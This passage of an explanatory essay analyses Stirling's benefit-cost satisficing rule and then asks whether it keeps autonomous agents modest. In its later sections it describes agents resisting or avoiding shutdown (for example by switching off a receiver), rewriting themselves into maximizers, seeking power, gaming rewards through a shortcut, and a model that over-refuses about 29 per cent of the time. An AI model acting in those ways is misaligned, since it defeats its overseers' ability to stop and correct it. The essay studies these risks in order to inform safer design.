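The rule can reject every option if b is above 1, but this still does not depend on how good the options are. At b = 1.5, three identical routes that each deliver 10 parcels for one unit of charge all fail, because each has a third of the total benefit and a third of the total cost. But if two routes each deliver a single parcel, one for 100 units of charge and the other for 1,000, the 100-unit route passes easily, because it has half the total benefit and only an eleventh of the total cost.

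A search for alternatives can also succeed only because it turns up a useless option. At b = 1.5, a route must deliver 1.5 parcels per unit of charge, so the robot choosing between North and South rejects both and looks for alternatives. It finds the loop road, which is useless, but adding it lowers the standard to 0.75. Both original routes now pass, and the search ends.

Stirling and colleagues suggest another warning sign. If no option has a clearly favourable ratio of benefit to cost, the decision is "tense", and the agent may be poorly equipped for its task. But the three identical routes would also produce this warning, since each has a ratio of exactly 1, even though that robot is very well equipped.

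Scaling causes a related problem for an agent that examines options one at a time and stops at the first one that passes. To test an option, the agent needs the total benefit and total cost of all the options, including those it has not examined. If it totals only the options examined so far, the first option has all of the benefit and all of the cost, so both of its scores are 1 and the agent accepts it whenever b is 1 or less.

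### Are the scores supposed to be relative?

Stirling and colleagues could reply that selectability and rejectability are meant to be shares, since the agent has one unit of each to divide among the options. They also say that every decision problem starts from a limited set of options that the decision maker considers relevant. On this view, adding the loop road creates a new problem, and there is no reason to expect the old verdicts to hold.

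This reply works well for Levi's theory of belief, because exactly one of his answers is true and a new possible answer has to take its probability from the others. It might also suit a charity that has to hold money in reserve for every project on its list. But adding the loop road takes no parcels away from South and does not reduce its charge. Stirling and colleagues accept that more than one option might succeed, which removes the logical reason for making selectabilities sum to 1.

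Once the scores are in place, the comparison of pS with b·pR is intrinsic, because the test for South uses only South's two scores and b. This is a narrower defence of the rule, and it doesn't cover the scaling that produces the two scores, which is extrinsic because it depends on the other options. Similarly, we can check whether a runner came in the top three by looking only at their finishing position, but that position depends on all the other runners.

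The designer could also cancel the effect by adjusting b whenever the list of options changes. If b equals k·(ΣC/ΣB) for some constant k, the rule becomes B(u)/C(u) ≥ k, and the rest of the list no longer matters. This is the unnormalized rule in a more complicated form.

### Common units

The unnormalized version avoids all these problems. It compares each option's benefit with that option's cost, so adding or removing other options never changes whether it is accepted. The rule satisfies contraction consistency, and it can reject every option on a bad list or accept every option on a good one. An agent using it can learn something from an empty satisficing set.

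A fixed standard is harder to apply with several agents. The group's selectabilities and rejectabilities both come from Stirling's interdependence function, by adding up the same table of numbers in different orders. Their totals are therefore equal, even if the designer does not set them to 1. Whether an option passes still depends on the other options in the list, and a designer who wanted a fixed standard would have to adjust the multiple b for each list.

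For a single agent, the main difficulty is finding a common unit for gains and losses. Stirling and colleagues call a choice intrinsically rational if its gains at least equal its losses, "provided the gains and losses can be expressed in commensurable units". Cost-benefit analysis uses money for this, while they use scaling.

Scaling does remove the original units. If the designer measures charge in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours, every raw cost becomes a thousand times larger, but the rejectabilities stay the same. Without scaling, b would have to be a thousand times smaller to keep the same standard.

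However, scaling sets the exchange rate between parcels and charge according to which options are on the list, rather than by a judgment of what charge is worth. At b = 1, a unit of charge is worth one parcel when the list has two routes, and half a parcel when the loop road is added. Without scaling, somebody has to supply the exchange rate, which may be easy for electricity and delivery fees but is much harder when the cost is a risk of injury.

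Both versions also need a meaningful zero. Ordinary utilities do not have one, because adding the same constant to all of an agent's utilities does not change its preferences. At b = 1, South fails the unnormalized test with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 5. If we add 10 to the benefits of both North and South, South's benefit becomes 14 and it passes. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as no benefit, such as delivering no parcels.

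### Where the scores and b come from

Stirling and Moon say that how to construct the scores depends heavily on the application. Goodrich and colleagues' driving study gives the clearest example of a method. It computed both scores as shares of recorded samples, so they did not depend on how many other actions the driver could take.

The cost of carrying on at a given headway depended on which situations the researchers recorded. It would have been higher if the experiment had included more vehicles cutting in at long distances and drivers had braked for them. The rule therefore judged each option against past situations instead of other options. This is an improvement, because past data do not change every time a planner adds a route, but somebody still has to choose suitable data.

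This also affects what b means. In the derivation of the rule, the value with the lowest error in the simulator, 0.20, corresponds to a weight of about 0.83 on benefit and 0.17 on cost. The fitted value also reflects how the two frequency scales happen to line up, so it doesn't show that drivers care five times as much about making progress as about safety.

Stirling and colleagues complain that aspiration levels are arbitrary, and without normalization the same complaint applies to b. Normalizing gives b = 1 a natural meaning, but it requires surveying every option, which satisficing was originally meant, in part, to avoid. A designer therefore has to choose between a standard that depends on the other options and one that comes from outside the list.

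Engineers are used to setting such numbers by trial and error. Stirling and colleagues describe how control engineers design a regulator that keeps a system near a target without using too much effort. The engineers pick a relative weight for the two aims, calculate the optimal controller, and adjust the weight until the balance looks acceptable. A designer could tune b the same way, but the tuned value would carry over to new lists of options only in the unnormalized version. With scaled scores, a b tuned on two routes would set a different standard when the planner found a third.

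A practical compromise is to divide by fixed amounts instead of the list's totals. Suppose the robot has 20 parcels to deliver in a day and a battery that holds 20 units of charge. North delivers 30 per cent of the parcels using 25 per cent of the charge, and South delivers 20 per cent using the same charge. At b = 1 North passes and South fails, whether or not the loop road is on the list. If snow makes every route use ten times as much charge, they all fail, and the robot has a good reason to wait or ask for help. The operator still has to decide whether delivering a quarter of the day's parcels is worth a quarter of the battery, and may want a lower b if the parcels contain urgent medicine.

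## Would an autonomous system using this rule stay modest in its aims?

Some AI safety researchers want agents that pursue a goal without pushing it to its extreme. A maximizer does whatever its utility function ranks highest, and that function may leave out things people care about. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A system that aimed only for a reasonable profit would have less reason to take that risk.

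*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes this worry. Designers usually give an agent a proxy, a simplified measure of what people want. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy in an astronomical amount of detail. A much less detailed proxy can still be useful if the designers limit the agent's capabilities enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a related intuition that ways of cheating a reward take more optimization to discover than the behaviour the designers wanted. An agent that optimizes less strongly may therefore never find the cheats.

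Stirling's rule looks like a candidate for such an agent, since it accepts any option whose benefit is high enough relative to its cost. But safety researchers who write about satisficing usually mean Simon's version, and none appears to have applied these arguments to Stirling's. Any conclusion about his rule therefore has to be deduced from its published definitions.

### Counting harm as a cost

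The rule is attractive for safety mainly because it scores harm separately. Rejectability, as Stirling and colleagues define it, already covers hazards, and a designer could add property damage, risk to bystanders and effects that are hard to reverse.

Suppose a delivery robot can go by the street, with a benefit of 8 and a cost of 4, or take a shortcut through a crowded playground, with a benefit of 12 and a cost of 15. In the unnormalized version at b = 1, the shortcut fails because its cost exceeds its benefit, even though it serves the delivery better. If a stricter designer raised b to 2, the street would still just pass.

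An agent that maximized benefit minus cost would also avoid the playground, so the protection comes from counting the harm and not from satisficing. That protection isn't absolute either. If the parcel became more urgent and the benefit of the shortcut rose to 15, the rule would accept the shortcut even though the danger to the children was the same.

### Standing by and shutting down

A zero-cost option always passes the test pS(u) ≥ b·pR(u), however strict b is and however good the other options are, because its benefit can't be negative and b times zero is zero. The dominance test can remove it only if another zero-cost option has a greater benefit. If standing by and accepting shutdown both have zero cost, the agent always has an acceptable way to do nothing. This matters for safety because an agent often has a reason to resist a shutdown that would keep it from finishing its goal.

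However, Stirling and colleagues usually assume that every option has some cost. An option with no benefit then always fails, because zero is less than b times any positive cost. A robot that waits in a corridor uses some battery charge and may get in someone's way. If the designer counts these small costs and gives waiting no benefit, the rule forbids it. To allow waiting, the designer has to set its cost to exactly zero or give it some benefit.

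Even if shutdown is an accepted option, the agent may not choose it. An agent that takes the accepted option with the highest net score will prefer any option whose benefit exceeds b times its cost to shutdown. An agent that instead picks at random from ten accepted options will shut down one time in ten.

Goodrich and colleagues describe drivers' habit of continuing with whatever still passes. The same habit could keep an autonomous system from looking for more ambitious plans, but it could also keep a robot working after its operator has asked it to stop. The request has an effect only if it changes the scores. In the street example, it might add 10 to the cost of continuing, bringing that cost to 14 and making the delivery unacceptable. But a robot that could switch off its receiver beforehand would avoid the extra cost, so the designer would need to make switching off the receiver costly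 too.

If standing by has no cost, at least one option always passes, so the agent never needs Goodrich and colleagues' remedies for an empty satisficing set. Both remedies could be dangerous. Lowering b would relax the limit on costs just when every option is too costly, and learning a new skill could make an unsafe system more capable.

### When only the extreme option passes

In another invented example, a trading program can make one of two ordinary trades or try to corner the market by buying enough of an asset to control its price. Benefit is the expected profit and cost is the money at risk, both in thousands of dollars.

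| Option | Benefit | Cost | pS | pR | Scores sum to 1, b = 1 | Unnormalized, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ordinary trade | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | fails | passes |
| Second ordinary trade | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | fails | passes |
| Corner the market | 980 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.8 | passes | passes |

When the scores sum to 1, only the extreme option, cornering the market, passes, because the list as a whole provides 100 units of benefit per unit of cost and each ordinary trade provides only 10. If cornering the market were not on the list, both ordinary trades would pass.

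Raising b doesn't keep the system's aims modest. Cornering the market brings 122.5 units of benefit per unit of cost, so in both versions of the rule, any b high enough to exclude it also excludes the ordinary trades. A high b makes an agent careful with resources, but the agent can still have very ambitious aims if their cost is low.

The unnormalized version accepts all three options, so the outcome depends on how the program chooses among them. A program that picks at random corners the market a third of the time. One that picks the highest net score always corners the market, because that option scores 972 and each ordinary trade scores 9.

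The designer could correct the cost score, which omits the harm that a market crash would do to everyone else. At b = 1, the rule rejects cornering the market if its cost is above 98 when the scores sum to 1, or above 980 in the unnormalized version. But the designer would have to foresee the crash and put a large enough number on it. The cost score is itself a proxy, and the agent gives no weight to harms that the score leaves out.

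Another remedy is to cap the benefit. If the designer counts no profit beyond 10, all three options have a benefit of 10. The scaled rule then rejects cornering the market and accepts the ordinary trades. The unnormalized rule still accepts all three at b = 1, because 10 is more than 8, but the dominance test removes the extreme option. The cap makes the program modest, but the designer has to supply it because Stirling's rule sets only a minimum for benefit relative to cost.

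### Would the agent turn itself into a maximizer?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that an agent with modest aims may not keep them if it can rewrite its own program. Armstrong's satisficer aims only for a certain level of expected utility. If utility is the number of paperclips and the target is 9, the agent meets it by being 90 per cent sure of having made ten.

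A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Expected utility is therefore at least as high if the agent becomes a maximizer as it is if the agent stays a satisficer. If the agent needs a complicated plan to reach its target, it may find it easiest to rewrite itself as a maximizer, which then carries out the plan.

A commenter on the post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. A satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, which it can refuse in order to take 10. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, so it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below its target. A maximizer would hold out for 10, so it expects (8 + 10)/2 =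 9, which meets the target.

Other commenters objected that a proper satisficer would gain nothing from more than 9 paperclips, so it would have no reason to change. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a utility function that stops rising at 9. It might still go to extremes, such as obsessively counting its paperclips to make sure it has enough.

Stirling's rule has no fixed target, but the game show can be adapted to the unnormalized version at b = 1. Suppose entry costs the equivalent of 9 paperclips, and the agent would accept the first offer it received. Entering then fails the rule because its expected benefit is only 8.5. If the agent first rewrote itself as a maximizer, the expected benefit would be 9, which passes if the rewriting is free but fails if it costs even 0.1. If the final prize were 100 paperclips instead of 10, the maximizer would expect 54,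 and rewriting would have to cost more than 45 for the plan to fail.

More generally, an agent that maximizes its expected net score does at least as well on that score as one that picks arbitrarily among the accepted options. So if carrying on as before passes the unnormalized test, becoming such a maximizer also passes, ignoring the cost of the change itself. An agent that maximized benefit alone might run up large costs and fail the test.

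Despite the title of Armstrong's post, this means only that the change is acceptable, not that the agent would want it. An agent using Stirling's rule could still decline it, especially if staying at home has a cost score of zero. But a designer who relies on the agent's modesty would want the rule to exclude the change, which it does only if the cost score covers self-modification.

A commenter also pointed out that a satisficer might build a maximizing helper, which could keep working after its creator was satisfied. Under Stirling's rule, the cost of building the helper would need to include everything the helper might do later.

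Pressure to maximize can also come from outside the agent. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), competition may favour agents that behave like maximizers even if nobody designed them that way. Reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so gives them an explicit objective. A company that trained a system to apply Stirling's rule would have to make sure the training did not reward it for going further.

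### Does choosing at random prevent power-seeking?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that an agent that picks at random from the acceptable options is often no less likely to seek power than one that always takes the best. They define seeking power as moving to positions from which an agent can reach many different outcomes. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with only one.

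The video game Pac-Man illustrates the idea. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer picks at random from those worth at least 3. In two of the six possible orders, death is worth 0 and the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are acceptable, so it survives half the time. No order makes death more likely than survival.

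The general result compares a small set of outcomes with a larger one that contains several copies of it. In the game, the two fruits count as two copies of the single outcome, death. If the larger set contains n copies, then at least n times as many rearrangements of the utilities favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for any method of choosing that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including satisficing, maximizing and even minimizing utility.

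They cite Simon's satisficing but not Stirling's. Stirling's rule still fits their definition of a satisficer if the agent chooses at random, with the net score J(u) as the utility and zero as the threshold. This is true of both versions of the rule, because the totals stay the same when two outcomes exchange both their benefits and their costs.

The result also requires that the designer could have given the agent any of the rearranged utilities. For Stirling's rule, this means the designer could have swapped the costs of shutting down and staying on. If costs measure physical facts, such as energy use, the designer can choose which outcomes are beneficial but can't rearrange the costs, so the proof no longer applies.

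An invented variation on Pac-Man shows how much this matters. A robot can shut down at zero cost or stay on in either of two ways, and the three outcomes have benefits of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The robot uses the unnormalized rule at b = 1 and picks at random from the options that pass. The table counts the six possible orders.

| Cost of each way of staying on | Shutdown more likely | Equally likely | Staying on more likely |
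|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

With a cost of 6, an outcome in which the robot stays on needs a benefit of 10 to pass, and the tendency to stay on disappears. If the cost is 4, a benefit of 5 is enough, and the tendency returns. The number of options that pass also matters. If shutdown and 99 ways of staying on all pass, the robot shuts down only one time in a hundred.

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not proved that real systems will seek power. They count possible goals, and designers do not pick goals at random. Their result does show that replacing "best" with "good enough" does not by itself remove the tendency, so with Stirling's rule any improvement has to come from the costs.

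### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed to limit optimization. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a person doing the same job, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

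A quantilizer with q set to 0.1 can make no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If human traders try to corner the market once in every 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer copying them would do so at most once in 10,000, even if nobody had listed a market crash as a cost. Stirling's rule offers no comparable protection because it ignores how unusual an action is. In the trading example, the scaled version of the rule makes cornering the market the only acceptable choice.

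The protection depends on the base distribution. Ten times a small risk may still be too much, and a trusted source may not exist for tasks nobody has done before. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a different method for training safer agents, lists quantilizing as an option when the distribution of returns is reliable, but notes that "good enough" is hard to assess. A designer using Stirling's rule has a similar difficulty choosing b.

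*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing gains little over using the model that generates the base actions, because whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation. To pick from the top 1 per cent, a simple quantilizer has to generate and rank about a hundred actions for each one it takes.

Turner and Tadepalli's result also covers quantilizers, but only those whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. A distribution based on cautious people would not meet that condition.

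### Aspiration sets and hard limits

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) replace the maximum with a target region in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The user chooses several measures and states which combinations of their expected totals are acceptable. A user might ask an agent to buy exactly ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent would fail if it bought a thousand, however cheap they were.

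Before acting, the agent works out which totals it can reach from each situation. At every step it chooses an action and a new target region for each situation that might follow, so that the expected totals stay within the user's original region. If the request is feasible, the algorithm guarantees success. There are usually many ways to succeed, so the agent can choose more cautious actions.

Like Stirling, Dima and colleagues keep different measures separate. But Stirling's rule lets a larger benefit justify a larger cost, while a target region can limit each. In the trading example, a user could ask for an expected profit between 5 and 20 with no more than 2 at risk. Both ordinary trades meet this request, but cornering the market does not.

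The targets apply to expected totals, however, so a plan with a small chance of an extreme outcome can still qualify. A program that had a 1 per cent chance of cornering the market and otherwise did nothing would have an expected profit of 9.8 and an expected cost of 0.08, both within the limits. The user would need a further safety criterion to exclude it. The method also requires an accurate model of the environment, and the guarantee covers only tasks in which the same situation never occurs twice.

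Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, add limits that no benefit can override. Their bartleby-1.2 is a small language model that decides which of several proposed actions a software agent may carry out. It builds on a theory by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a decision maker raises or lowers its aspirations for several goals in turn. Each goal also has a floor, and if every action falls below at least one floor, the model rejects them all.

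One concern is that a program that has to pick something from a list will carry out the "lesser evil" even if the only proposals are to delete a live database or to crack the system's passwords. The scaled version of Stirling's rule has the same defect when b is 1 or less, since at least one option always passes. The unnormalized version can reject both proposals, but a large enough benefit would make either acceptable.

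In one set of tests, all the proposed actions were bad. bartleby-1.2 refused in all 80 cases, while a version of the model without a refusal option never refused. But an ordinary model with a refusal option added also refused every time, so the refusals were due mostly to that option rather than to Selten's theory. This supports including a free "do nothing" option in every list that an agent using Stirling's rule considers.

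The ordinary model could not adjust when operators changed the floors. In the same security tests, bartleby-1.2 adjusted correctly in 24 of 48 cases. It was also overcautious, refusing about 29 per cent of the time in tests where a safe action was available. A floor helps only if the program detects the danger, because the program compares the floor with its own estimate of how each action would turn out.

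### Training an agent with a bounded reward

A designer might hope to get modest behaviour by training an agent on a reward that it can satisfy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this in simple computer worlds. In one, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned one reward for finishing and another for relieving three artificial needs that grew over time. The second reward could never total more than 0.75 per attempt.

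Metoyer then gave some agents a shortcut, an action that reset their needs directly. Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the shortcut, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second world, they learned it in 0 of 20 runs with the shortcut and 20 of 20 without it.

The agents failed even though they could have earned more by finishing the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world, and in every one, some way of finishing earned more than 0.75, the most an agent could get without finishing. The best strategy was to use the shortcut once or twice and then complete the task, but the agents never learned this, and their behaviour stayed close to random. Limiting the reward therefore did not stop the shortcut from ruining the training.

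Giving the shortcut a cost worked better. In the first world, a cost of 0.1 per use restored success in every run, but with a cost of 0.01 only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. This gives some support for assigning side effects and shortcuts an explicit cost, as Stirling's rule allows. It does not test the acceptance rule itself, because the training method still pushed the agents towards higher rewards. Metoyer also knew which action was the shortcut and could assign it a cost, but the designer of a more capable system may not know what shortcuts it will find.
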